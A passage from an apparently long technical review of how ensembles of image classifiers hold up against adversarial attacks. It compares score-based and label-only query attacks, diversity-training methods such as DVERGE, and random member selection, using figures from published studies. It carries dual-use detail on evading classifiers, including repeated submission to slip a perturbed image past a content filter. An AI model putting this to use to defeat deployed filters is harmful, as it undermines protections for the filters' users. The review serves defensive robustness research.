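The problem is much worse on real images. HopSkipJump's median l2 distance for the same ResNet after 20,000 queries was 0.13, so the nearest boundary is typically no further away than that. In the NES attacks of Dong and colleagues, the random change to each colour value had a standard deviation of 0.001. The resulting movement straight towards a flat boundary has the same standard deviation, so a boundary at 0.13 is 130 standard deviations away. If every member's boundary is about that far away, NES will get identical vote shares from every query.

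Square Attack has a better chance because it changes values by the full limit and can flip a vote in one step. But it discards every square that leaves the vote shares unchanged, even one that brings two members close to switching. A patient attacker can also use the shares to find where the first member switches its vote, then follow that boundary. In the example, it is at 0.35.

### Where the vote's boundary lies

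A vote can fail without every member being wrong, and this can bring its boundary closer to the image. In the linear model with an odd number of members $M$, the attacker has to turn $k=(M+1)/2$ of them. The shortest change that does so is $\sqrt{k/(1+(k-1)\rho)}$ times as long as for one member. This is the formula for averaging with $k$ in place of $M$:

| Members | Averaging, cosine 0 | Voting, cosine 0 | Averaging, cosine 0.25 | Voting, cosine 0.25 |
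|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.51 |

When the members are equal, an ensemble that votes looks safer under a score-based attack than one that averages, even though its adversarial examples are closer to the original input. When the members are unequal, the averaging ensemble can have the closer adversarial examples, because a single network with large logits or a weak spot can shift the average a lot but has only one vote.

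Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, found both patterns. Their members had adversarial training, of three kinds called PGD, TRADES and MART, so the figures say nothing about how robust undefended members would be. They do allow a comparison of the two rules. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under strong white-box attacks at a limit of about 8/255:

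| Three members | Summed logits | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All TRADES | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| One of each kind | 51.9% | 57.3% |

A single TRADES network scored 54.1%, so voting among three of them added less than a point, while summing their logits added more than two. In the mixed ensemble, most of the adversarial images that defeated the summed logits fooled only the PGD network, and the other two outvoted it. Voting can therefore provide some real protection as well as masking, at least when the members are of different kinds.

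The same experiments show roughly how much masking can inflate a result. Devvrit and colleagues attacked the mixed vote with FAB, a white-box method. Accuracy was 77% when FAB followed the summed logits, which are the wrong signal for a vote, but only 60% when it followed whichever member was closest to switching away from the correct label.

### Label-only attacks as a test for masking

A decision-based attack ignores scores, so scores that barely change with the input cannot stop it. Brendel and colleagues showed this with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. The second network's probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. Distillation had reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples. Its changes to the images were 8% larger than for an ordinary network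 on MNIST and 52% larger on CIFAR-10, comparing the square roots of the median squared sizes.

HopSkipJump shows the difference between masking and robustness even more clearly. On MNIST, with an l-infinity limit of 0.3 and 50,000 queries, it succeeded on 99% of images against a distilled network and 11% against an adversarially trained one. Chen and colleagues also attacked region-based classification, which takes a majority vote over one network's labels for random points around the image. With only 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 82% of images at the same limit. This was not a fixed ensemble, because the votes came from a single network and varied from query to query. But the result does show that choosing the label by vote offers little protection by itself, even when randomness makes the attack's binary search less reliable.

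Devvrit and colleagues ran RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels, on their voting ensembles to check their white-box results. Accuracy was 61.6% to 62.6% under RayS, compared with 54.9% to 57.3% under the strongest white-box attack. If accuracy had been lower under RayS, the white-box figures would have been suspect. In Chen and Gu's tests, some single defended networks were up to 28 percentage points less accurate under RayS than under PGD, a white-box attack.

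### Tree ensembles

Tree ensembles gave researchers an example of flat scores long before they combined neural networks by voting. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to the input, such as whether a value is above 0.3, and returns a constant for each combination of results. A random forest averages many trees trained on different samples of the data, or takes their vote. Boosting trains trees one after another to correct the errors so far, and adds up their outputs. In their ordinary form, random forests and boosted trees are fixed ensembles of undefended members. Their scores move in steps, so a small change to the input usually leaves the scores the same.

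The stepped outputs of tree ensembles did not make them safe from evasion. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) treated evasion as an optimisation problem, searching for the smallest change that gets past the whole ensemble. Random forests and boosted trees both proved highly vulnerable, according to the summary in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026). Because the optimisation uses full knowledge of the trees, it shows that small evasions exist but not how many queries it takes to find them.

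An attacker with only labels can still search for adversarial examples, because the distance to the boundary can vary smoothly even where the scores don't. Suppose a forest changes its label once a certain value has risen by 0.3. If a unit step in some direction raises that value by $c$, the boundary is $0.3/c$ away in that direction. A slightly larger $c$ makes the distance slightly shorter, so the attacker can work out how to improve the direction. The Opt attack, a forerunner of RayS, measures this distance by binary search and follows its slope. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a random forest with input pixels reduced to two levels. They conclude from their experiments that a model's lack of gradients does not stop their attack.

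Work on tree ensembles also suggests a way to make label-only attacks harder. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues report that Smutz and Stavrou (2016) had a malware detector return "uncertain" when the members of its ensemble disagreed too much. Chen and colleagues list this kind of extra label as one possible defence against HopSkipJump, since it would widen the boundary into a band that an attacker who needs a definite "harmless" would have to cross. This is an added defence, though, and it also leaves some honest users without an answer.

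### Direct tests on fixed ensembles

There is less empirical evidence for label-only attacks than for score-based ones. Zimmer and Karame compared ensembles with single networks using Square Attack, which needs scores, and there seems to be no similar comparison using a label-only attack on ordinary image networks.

The closest test of this question is by Dong and colleagues, who ran Boundary Attack and a faster successor, the Evolutionary attack, against the ADP ensemble and a single ordinary ResNet-56, with an l2 limit of 1. ADP combines three ResNet-110 networks, so it differs from the baseline in network design as well as training. Dong and colleagues present the results as curves and say the defences behaved similarly under score-based attacks, where ADP kept a little accuracy and the ordinary network kept none. The only CIFAR-10 defence they single out as resistant to the label-only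 attacks adds random noise.

The other direct test found a much larger effect, but it is less relevant to image classifiers. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues built ten classifiers for a synthetic problem with 600 data points, ten features and two classes. Each classifier used a different subset of the features, ranging from one feature to all ten. The attack, called Multi-Line Search, receives only labels and uses binary search along feature directions. It succeeded in every case against a single support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with a wide margin, but in 35.6% of cases against the ensemble without random selection. For 65.5% of the data points, the attack also needed more queries against that ensemble than against the single classifier.

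This result may not be an effect of combining members. Each member was trained on data with added noise, which is itself a defence, and the comparison does not include attacks on individual members. The attack was also designed for classifiers in which one class occupies a convex region, one without dents or holes. A sum over ten feature subsets need not produce such a region, so the attack may have failed in some cases because it did not suit the ensemble. HopSkipJump and RayS do not rely on convexity, so running either on the same ensemble would show how many of the remaining 64% of cases really resist attack.

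## Whether differences among the members change the result

Most of the ensembles discussed so far combine networks that learned the same task from the same images. A defender could argue that these ensembles fall to a patient attacker because networks with the same training data share the same weaknesses, so a change that fools one will often fool the rest. If the members had different weaknesses, the attacker would need one change that fools several of them, and there might be none within the perturbation limit. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds that each member could stay fragile by itself, so the ensemble might avoid the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training.

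Different random starting weights make networks differ only weakly, so a fair test of this claim needs members that differ more. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published four methods that train the members to differ, called ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS. The resulting ensembles are no longer undefended, but they are useful here because their members differ much more than those of a plain ensemble. If these ensembles still fail, the accidental differences in a plain ensemble are unlikely to protect it.

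### Why ordinary networks share adversarial examples

The usual explanation is a 2019 conjecture that image classifiers learn two kinds of patterns. Some, such as the shape of an ear, mean something to people and survive small changes to the photograph. Others, called non-robust features, predict the label just as well on natural images, but people can't see them and a tiny change can reverse them. Networks use non-robust features because they improve accuracy, and separately trained networks tend to learn similar ones because the patterns are in the data. An attacker who reverses such a pattern for one network therefore also reverses it for the others.

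Yang and colleagues measured this on two ordinary ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They altered a picture of one class, say a truck, until a hidden layer of one network responded much as it does to a picture of another class, say a cat. Then they gave the altered picture to the other network. With changes of up to 0.03 per colour value, the second network's average loss on the correct label was 1.73, which corresponds to a typical probability of 18%. That probability fell to 4% at 0.05 and 1% at 0.07.

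Whole ensembles also share these weaknesses. Yang and colleagues built adversarial examples on ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20s and tested them on other ordinary ensembles of the same sizes. They made 30 adversarial versions of each image and counted the image as safe only if all 30 failed to fool the target. About 10% of images were safe at an l-infinity limit of 0.01 and practically none at 0.02, regardless of the number of members. When the attacker had the target's exact gradient, accuracy at 0.01 rose only from 1.1% with three members to 2.8% with eight, and at 0.02 it was zero for every size.

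*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) attributes the weakness of ensembles to a loss gradient that their members share. Its framework runs an attacker against a defender in rounds. In each round of the CIFAR-10 test, the defender picked one network at random, and the attacker received that network's gradient and took one step, with the total change to the image limited to 8/255. The attacker needed an average of 2.2 to 2.4 rounds to succeed against one ordinary network, 3.3 to 3.6 against two networks of different designs, and 4.6 against a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a VGG11 together. The random choice of network may explain part of this delay, so the test does not show how much the different designs contributed.

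To explain why the attacker kept succeeding, Ahmed and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.97 for pairs of one ResNet-18 and one VGG11. This evidence is weak, partly because each figure comes from a single image. They also describe the figures as similarities between loss gradients in the text, but as similarities between the accumulated changes to the image in the table's caption. Two attacks on the same pair of networks could well produce similar changes even if the networks' gradients differed a lot.

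Zimmer and Karame report a median cosine of about 0.25 between networks trained at different learning rates, which seems closer to the truth for ordinary networks and fits their query results better. At a cosine of 0.9, the linear model places a five-member ensemble's boundary only 4% farther away than a single member's, which could hardly explain a 14-point gain in robust accuracy.

How can adversarial examples transfer so well if the gradients are that different? Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance $\varepsilon$ straight down network A's gradient. If the cosine between the gradients of A and B is $\rho$, B's margin falls $\rho$ times as fast as it would along B's own gradient. On a linear surface, with B's boundary at distance $D_B$, the change also fools B if

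$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{D_B}{\rho}$$

Dong and colleagues found a median distance of 0.002 to the decision boundary for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The usual limit of 0.031 is about 15 times as large, so a cosine of 0.065 is enough for an adversarial example to transfer on the typical image. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value. Networks therefore need very little in common for adversarial examples to transfer, and making the members only somewhat less alike will not prevent it.

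### Four ways to train the members apart

**ADP** (adaptive diversity promoting) varies the scores that the members give to the wrong classes. For each training image, take a member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scale them to a list of length 1. With these lists as the columns of a matrix $V$, and $\mathcal L_i$ as member $i$'s ordinary training loss, ADP minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_i(x,y) \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta \log\det(V^\top V)$$

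The entropy $H(\bar p)$ is larger when the averaged prediction is less certain, which leaves some probability on the wrong classes to vary. The determinant measures how different the lists are. For two members, it equals one minus the squared cosine of the angle between their lists. For an image of a cat, it is 0 if both members put all their wrong-class probability on dog, and 1 if one puts it all on dog and the other puts it all on frog.

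The formula is meant to ensure that a change which pushes one member towards "dog" pushes another towards "frog", so that they don't agree on a wrong answer. But it uses only the scores on the training image itself, not how those scores change when the image changes. The same change to the image can therefore lower two members' scores for "cat" even if their second choices differ.

**GAL** (gradient alignment loss) works on those directions. It adds a penalty for each pair of members whose loss gradients point the same way:

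$$\sum_i \mathcal L_i(x,y) \;+\; \lambda \log \sum_{i<j} \exp\!\Big(\cos\big(\nabla_x \mathcal L_i,\, \nabla_x \mathcal L_j\big)\Big)$$

The exponential gives more weight to the most similar pairs. Gradient similarity is the quantity $\rho$ in the transfer formula, so GAL seems to address the problem directly. But it compares gradients only at the training image. An attack takes many steps, and gradients that are perpendicular at the start may align a short distance away.

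**TRS** (transferability reduced smooth ensemble) addresses this by also making the members smooth. Leaving out the constants that average over members and pairs, it minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_i \;+\; \sum_{i<j}\Big[\lambda_a \big|\cos(\nabla_x \mathcal L_i, \nabla_x \mathcal L_j)\big| + \lambda_b \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\big(\|\nabla \mathcal L_i(x')\|_2 + \|\nabla \mathcal L_j(x')\|_2\big)\Big]$$

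The last term penalises the steepest slopes of the loss near the image. If the loss is nearly flat there, a change built on one member has little effect on another, even where their gradients agree. This term would protect a single network too, so TRS does not test diversity alone.

**DVERGE** (the method of Yang and colleagues) separates the non-robust features themselves. Training starts from an ordinary ensemble and repeats these steps:

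1. Pick an image $x$, say a cat, and an unrelated image $x_s$ with label $y_s$, say a truck.
2. For each member $j$, search within $\varepsilon$ of the truck for an image $x'_j$ that makes one of $j$'s hidden layers respond as it does to the cat. A person still sees a truck, but member $j$ tends to label it cat.
3. Train every other member $i$ to label that image truck, by minimising

$$\mathbb E \sum_{j\neq i} \mathcal L_i\big(x'_j(x,x_s),\, y_s\big)$$

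The expectation is over random pairs of images and randomly chosen layers. Member $i$ can satisfy this objective by relying on patterns that member $j$ does not use, and those patterns may be fragile too.

Yang and colleagues first considered maximising the members' loss on each other's altered images, but that loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. Training the members to give the correct label, "truck", avoids the problem. It also makes DVERGE resemble adversarial training, except that each member trains on examples built against the others instead of against itself. The two methods also take a similar time to train. For three ResNet-20s, DVERGE took 10.5 hours and adversarial training 11.5, compared with 1 hour for a plain ensemble, 2 for ADP and 7.5 for GAL.

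### What the methods gained against transferred examples

Yang and colleagues built examples that fooled one member of a three-classifier ensemble, with perturbations limited to 0.03, and counted how often these also fooled another member. With ADP, 60% to 70% of the examples transferred in this way. GAL left two of its three members so similar that more than 80% transferred between them. With DVERGE, the rate was 3% to 6%.

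Examples could transfer unevenly between members of larger DVERGE ensembles. In a five-member ensemble trained with altered images at a limit of 0.07, 79% of the examples built on one member fooled another, while 48% of those built on the second fooled the first. Yang and colleagues used a limit of 0.05 instead for their main results with five and eight members.

They then attacked each ensemble with examples from separate surrogates, using the same 30-version test as for the plain ensembles. These are the accuracies with eight members:

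| Training | Unaltered images | Ordinary surrogates, limit 0.01 | Ordinary surrogates, limit 0.03 | Surrogates trained like the target, limit 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.4% | 9.7% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 21.2% | 0% | 1.4% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 75.1% | 21.7% | 5.4% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 32.0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.9% | not reported |

DVERGE's gain over the plain ensemble is large, and its clean accuracy is only about three points lower. This is the best support for the claim that differences among the members protect an ensemble. However, half of the gain at 0.03 disappears when the attacker also trains surrogates with DVERGE. Some of the DVERGE ensemble's resistance therefore comes from its difference from ordinary surrogates, and an attacker who knows the method can reduce that difference.

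Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested ADP as one of nine defences in *Beware the Black-Box*. Their main attacker has some or all of the training images, sends them to the defence and records the labels it returns. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on those labels to imitate the defence, and uses the surrogate to build adversarial examples. With all the CIFAR-10 training images, this takes at least 50,000 queries, but the attacker makes them only once and can then attack any number of images.

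Mahmood and colleagues scored each defence by its accuracy on the adversarial examples minus a single undefended network's accuracy on them. Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points. ADP did slightly worse than the undefended network on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The researchers could not explain the CIFAR-10 result, since ADP was slightly more accurate than the undefended network on clean images. They also cite an earlier finding that combining several ordinary networks gives no significant protection against a black-box attacker.

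Two other defences in the evaluation combine several models. One gives each class its own code word and trains an ensemble to produce the codes. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than no defence against all but the weakest attacker, who had 1% of the training images. The other, Buffer Zones, applies a different secret transformation to the image for each member and refuses to answer unless all members agree. Against one of the attacks it gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell by 17 points. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the refusals help because they leave the attacker with fewer labels for training the surrogate. The result does not separate the effect of the refusals from that of the differences among the members.

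None of these tests used a pure query attack. Mahmood and colleagues left such attacks out because even a little randomness in a defence can defeat them. A fixed ensemble has no such randomness, so their reason doesn't suggest that it would defeat these attacks too.

### What was left under direct attack

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, attacked the four kinds of ensemble with full access to their members. They suspected that earlier white-box tests had overestimated these defences for two reasons. First, the ensembles average their members' probabilities, and a confident member's probabilities hardly change with the image, so the gradient almost vanishes. Second, diversity training makes the members' gradients partly cancel, so their average is small or misleading to the attacker.

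Their attack, also called MORA, moves the image step by step like PGD but changes how much each member counts. It works with the members' logits, which do not flatten out as probabilities do. It gives a member more weight if lowering that member's margin would lower the ensemble's margin by more, and drops any member that it has already fooled. In the basic formula for averaged probabilities, the weight is proportional to

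$$s_j\,(1 + s_y - s_j)$$

where $s_y$ is the member's probability for the correct class and $s_j$ its probability for the closest rival. With only two classes, a member that is 60% sure gets about 24 times the weight of one that is 99% sure. MORA also combines these weighted logits with the ensemble's own output, and its strongest version tries each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

The improvement over PGD was often large. An eight-member GAL ensemble kept 53% accuracy under 500 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.01, but only 27% under the strongest version of MORA. Yu and colleagues obtained these accuracies with eight members and averaged probabilities:

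| Training | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.02 | Limit 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 27.4% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| TRS | 15.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 55.6% | 16.9% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues tested each method with three, five and eight members and three ways of combining them, for 36 ensembles in all. At a limit of 0.02, 27 of them kept at most 2% accuracy. The clearest exception was DVERGE with eight members, which kept 11% under voting, 17% with averaged probabilities and 23% with averaged logits. At 0.03, just below the usual 8/255, every ensemble fell below 5%. The TRS figures are less certain because Yu and colleagues had to train those models themselves and reached a clean accuracy of only about 70%.

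The table also shows some benefit from these methods. At a limit of 0.01, the plain ensemble of eight kept at most 2.8% accuracy, judging from Yang and colleagues' white-box test, while DVERGE kept 55.6%. DVERGE's training moved the boundary farther from most images, though rarely beyond the usual limit.

Diversity may not fully explain this. When Yang and colleagues matched only the early layers of the networks during training, each member on its own became noticeably harder to fool. Yu and colleagues likewise attribute DVERGE's result to its similarity to adversarial training.

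MORA also shows that an attacker doesn't have to fool most of the members. With eight members, the attack could succeed after fooling three if the ensemble averaged probabilities, or two if it averaged logits. A few members with strongly wrong scores can outweigh the rest, as in the invented cat picture, where changing one confident member's logits changed the label. If the ensemble votes, the attacker must fool enough members to win the vote, but voting was still the least robust of the three rules for most of these ensembles.

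Ahmed and colleagues suggested that training for diverse gradients could repair their defence, but they did not test it. GAL and TRS both train this way, and it was not enough in fixed ensembles. These results are dated and apply only to four methods from 2019 to 2021.

### Blocking transfer does not block a search

If the target and the surrogate react to different patterns, a change transferred from the surrogate has no effect on the target, and the attacker learns nothing about what would have worked. A query attacker measures the target's reactions directly, so they don't need any other model to react the same way.

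In the earlier case, two members that each react to a different half of the pixels are no safer together than apart under an l-infinity limit. An adversarial example built on one member doesn't change the other's scores, so it doesn't transfer. But a query attacker sees the average margin, which falls when either half changes in the right way, and can keep the changes to both halves.

Eight members with gradients at right angles would move a typical boundary only from 0.002 to about 0.006, even under the more favourable assumption that it moves by the full factor of the linear model. That is still well within the limit of 0.031, although transfer between these members would be impossible on a linear surface.

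In the measured results, resistance to transfer and resistance to direct attack sometimes move in opposite directions:

| Ensemble | Limit | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL, 3 members | 0.02 | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| GAL, 8 members | 0.02 | 46.5% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial training, 8 members | 0.03 | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| Adversarial training with DVERGE, 8 members | 0.03 | 76.8% | 40.8% |

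The three-member GAL ensemble resisted transferred examples better than the larger one but had no protection against MORA. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised accuracy by two points under transfer but lowered it by eight under a white-box attack. Similarly, Zimmer and Karame's seven-member ensemble, whose members were trained on separate random shares of the data, resisted transfer much better than it resisted Square Attack, which is a query attack.

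A query attacker is still weaker than MORA, which uses each member's logits and exact gradients. It sees only the averaged scores, so it can't tell which members are close to failing or give them more weight. Where the members' gradients cancel, the average score also changes less, so its slope is harder to estimate from a few hundred queries. The near-zero accuracies under MORA show that adversarial examples exist, but not how many queries it takes to find them.

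Diversity can therefore slow a query attack. About 56% of images survived MORA on the eight-member DVERGE ensemble at 0.01, so its typical boundary is a little farther away than that. If a plain ensemble's typical boundary is at 0.005, DVERGE roughly doubles the distance, and the linear model predicts about four times as many queries. That increase would be larger than the factor of 1.5 to 2.2 estimated earlier for five ordinary members, but training would take roughly ten times as long.

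Dong and colleagues found that ADP ensembles kept a little accuracy after 20,000 queries. MORA reduced the accuracy of ADP ensembles of three, five and eight members to 0.0% at the smaller limit of 0.02. The networks differed in size, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the images still classified correctly after the 20,000 queries probably had adversarial examples within the limit.

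## Whether random selection of members is what protects

A service with five trained networks can answer each query with the average of all five outputs or with the output of one network drawn at random. Averaging moves the decision boundary a little farther from the image but gives the attacker consistent scores to follow. Random selection makes the scores vary between queries of the same image. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021), which proposes a related defence, argues that even a little randomness can badly disrupt both gradient estimation and local search.

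### When two queries reach different members

Suppose an attacker wants the slope of the margin in some direction $u$. They query the image and get an answer from member $i$, then query the image moved a distance $h$ along $u$ and get an answer from member $j$. Their estimate of the slope is

$$\frac{m_j(x+hu)-m_i(x)}{h} = \frac{m_j(x+hu)-m_j(x)}{h} + \frac{m_j(x)-m_i(x)}{h}$$

The first term on the right is member $j$'s slope. The second is an error, equal to the difference between the two members' margins divided by the step. If the margins differ by 0.05 and the step is 0.01, the error is 5. If the true slope is 0.5, the error is ten times the slope the attacker is trying to measure. A fixed ensemble has no such error, because it averages the same members for both queries.

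With two members, both queries reach the same one half of the time and the error disappears, so its root mean square is $5/\sqrt2$, or about 3.5. Let $r$ be the ratio of this figure to the typical slope, here about 7. The cosine between the estimated and true gradients, which was $\sqrt{n/d}$ for noise-free scores, becomes

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{d\,(1+r^2)}}$$

if we ignore any difference between the members' gradients. In this example $1+r^2$ is 51, so 100 directions tell the attacker about as much as two did before. To get the old accuracy back, they need about 51 times as many directions.

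The factor depends heavily on the size of the probe step. Increasing the step to 0.05 reduces the factor from 51 to 3, if the scores stay roughly linear over the longer distance. On real networks, however, Qin and colleagues found that the same increase made NES fail more often, even without a defence.

Drawing several members and averaging them makes the noise smaller. If the members' margins on an image have variance $s^2$ and the service averages $k$ members drawn with replacement, the mean squared error of the slope is

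$$\frac{2s^2}{k\,h^2}$$

If the service never draws the same member twice for one query, the error is also multiplied by $(M-k)/(M-1)$. It reaches zero at $k=M$, where the random ensemble is the same as the fixed one.

Square Attack does not divide by a step size, so disagreement between members harms it less. Suppose member A's margin is 0.60, member B's is 0.55, and B set the attack's best value so far. If a square lowers both margins by 0.02, the ensemble returns 0.58 or 0.53, and the attack keeps the square only if B is selected. If A set the best value, the attack keeps a square that raises both margins by 0.02 whenever B is selected. However, the attack keeps a square that lowers both margins by 0.3 whichever member is selected.

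### What random selection gives up

Random selection loses the extra distance to the boundary that averaging provides. Take the earlier linear model with five equal members, a cosine of 0.5 between their gradients, and each member's boundary at a distance of 0.1. The formula used for majority voting gives the shortest change that fools a given number of them:

| Size of the change | Members fooled | Wrong answers, random selection | Wrong answers, fixed average |
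|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.115 | 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.122 | 3 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.126 | 4 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.129 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The fixed average withstands every change shorter than 0.129. With random selection, a change of 0.1 produces a wrong answer one time in five. Someone trying to get a picture past a content filter could submit the changed picture ten times and have an 89% chance of at least one success. So random selection has no geometric advantage here, and any protection must come from the noise it adds to the search.

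### Vo's experiments with random subsets

The most extensive test is a chapter of Vo's doctoral dissertation at the University of Adelaide, *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Vo trained 40 networks for MNIST and ten each for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. For each query, the service draws one or more networks at random, with replacement, and averages their logits.

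In Vo's own experiments, Square Attack could make the CIFAR-10 networks wrong on nearly half of all answers, which rules out Vo's estimate of how much random selection protects. Vo argues that if an attack needs $T$ queries against one network, its chance of getting the right sequence of answers from $K$ networks is only about $1/K^T$, or one in $10^{100}$ for ten networks and 100 queries. The estimate is wrong because an attacker doesn't need one particular sequence. The members share part of their slope, and any member's answers can reveal some of that shared part.

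Each attack had 10,000 queries. Vo used 500 images per dataset, all of which the defended classifier had labelled correctly 1,000 times in a row. The perturbation limits are presumably in l2, because they exceed 1. These are the results for networks that differ only in their random starting weights and have no training for diversity:

| Networks drawn per query | MNIST, limit 4.0 | CIFAR-10, limit 0.8 | CIFAR-10, limit 4.0 |
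|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 97.1% | 55.4% |
| 5 | 70.8% | 97.7% | 52.3% |
| 8 | not tested | 98.2% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 49.0% | not tested | not tested |
| 30 | 40.0% | not tested | not tested |

On MNIST, robustness at a limit of 4.0 falls by half as the service averages more networks per query, which the noise formula predicts. On CIFAR-10, the number of networks averaged makes little difference at that limit, but at a limit of 0.8, averaging more networks gives higher robustness.

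Vo also attacked the fixed ensembles and single undefended networks, but shows those results only as curves. Vo says that attacking an ensemble is "not hard" when all members answer together, and that such ensembles are only slightly more robust than single networks. Random selection was more robust than both on all three datasets.

These CIFAR-10 limits are generous to the attacker. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples at a median l2 distance of 0.13 from the original images, about a sixth of the 0.8 limit. Random selection can't move the members' boundaries, so the images almost certainly still had adversarial examples well within the limit. The high scores therefore mean that Square Attack failed to find them or stopped too early.

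### A question about when the attack stops

Vo measures robustness by sending the finished adversarial image back to the classifier many times and averaging the share of correct answers. A classifier that picks one of ten networks at random for each query therefore scores 90% on an image that fools only one of them. Square Attack normally stops at the first negative margin, and under random selection one weak member can produce that margin by answering a single query. If Vo ran the attack this way, it would often have stopped after fooling one member, even with thousands of queries left.

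Vo's MNIST results fit this explanation closely. With one ordinary network drawn per query and a limit of 1.6, robustness was:

| Networks in the set | Expected if each attack fools exactly one | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 91.9% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| 40 | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The disagreement between two randomly drawn networks should hardly depend on whether the set has 10 or 40 members, so noise alone would not explain the steady rise. On CIFAR-10, with ten networks and a limit of 0.8, the measured figure was exactly 90.0%. This evidence is circumstantial, and at larger limits the images clearly fooled several members at once. But an attacker who kept going until most repeated answers were wrong might have done much better. Until someone runs that test, Vo's percentages are best read as results against an attack not adapted to random selection.

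### Training for random selection

Vo's own method uses Stein variational gradient descent to train the networks to have different weights. Each update lowers the classification loss and pushes apart networks whose weights are too similar. On CIFAR-10, with five networks drawn and a limit of 4.0, this raised robustness from 52.3% to 65.8%. On STL-10, at a limit of 6.0, robustness rose from 82.9% to 92.8%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on STL-10.

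The training objective also shows that random selection needs good individual members in a way that averaging does not. Vo first trained the networks only to be accurate as a group. On CIFAR-10, the average of all ten was right 89.8% of the time, but nine of the ten had an accuracy of about 15% or less on their own. Five drawn at random scored only 39.8%. Vo then added the loss of one randomly chosen member $i$ to each training step:

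$$\ell\Big(\tfrac1K\textstyle\sum_{k} f_k(x),\,y\Big) + \ell\big(f_i(x),\,y\big)$$

With this addition, every network reached at least 86.9% by itself, and five drawn at random reached 92.4%.

Vo's project page, *Diffusing Defense Against Black-box Attacks*, presents the random-subset idea again and lists it as work in progress.

### Two nearly identical networks

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that the protection comes from randomness, at least against standard attacks. Farshadfar, Sadeghzadeh Mesgar and Jalili (2025), in *Divergent Twins Fencing*, answered CIFAR-10 queries with one of two ResNet-18 networks. They made the second by copying the first one's weights and training the copy for another 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Their main method adds a loss term that makes the two networks' outputs differ on noisy images, but they also tested a version without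 it, in which both networks had only ordinary training.

NES and Bandits had 1,000 queries per image. The table shows how often they succeeded, including against the random noise defence of Qin and colleagues, which adds noise to the input of a single network:

| Target | NES | Bandits |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 86% | 84% |
| Two networks, ordinary training | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Two networks, trained to differ | 19.9% | 35.0% |
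| One network, input noise of 0.01 | 18.2% | 39.3% |

Farshadfar and colleagues found that alternating between two ordinarily trained networks cut the success rate of NES by about 50 percentage points, but they did not test an average of the same two networks. The second network began as a copy of the first, so their gradients were probably very similar, and the linear model predicts almost no gain from averaging such a pair. Alternating between them can still greatly distort a finite-difference estimate, because the attacker divides even a small difference in their outputs by a small step.

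Adding noise to the input of a single network worked about as well as the two networks trained to differ, slightly better against NES and slightly worse against Bandits. A defender who wants unpredictable scores therefore may not need several classifiers. Vo found random selection better than input noise, but the noise in that comparison reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.1% to 87.6%, compared with a loss of only 0.6 points for Farshadfar and colleagues. The two studies probably used different amounts of noise.

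The mean number of queries fell from 158 to 57 when Bandits attacked the two ordinarily trained networks. The mean leaves out failed attacks, so this drop does not mean that the attack became easier.

### The one comparison with the same members

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues compared fixed and random use of the same type of ensemble. Their full method, RESSAP, draws about a third of its ten classifiers for each query and adds up their probabilities. They also tested it with random selection switched off:

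| | Attack success | Points that took more queries than the single classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without random selection | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| With random selection | 32.5% | 78.1% |

Clean accuracy was 96.5% in both cases. Random selection made little difference to how often the attack succeeded. Chance could easily produce a gap of three points, even if the figures cover all 600 data points. Random selection had a larger effect on the number of queries.

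The attack in this experiment uses only labels, which may explain why the effect was smaller than in the tests with NES. Far from the boundary, every subset of classifiers returns the same label, so random selection does not change what the attacker sees. It interferes with a binary search only in the last few steps, where some subsets return "harmless" and others "malicious". The earlier doubts about the synthetic data and the choice of attack apply here too.

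### Averaging the randomness away

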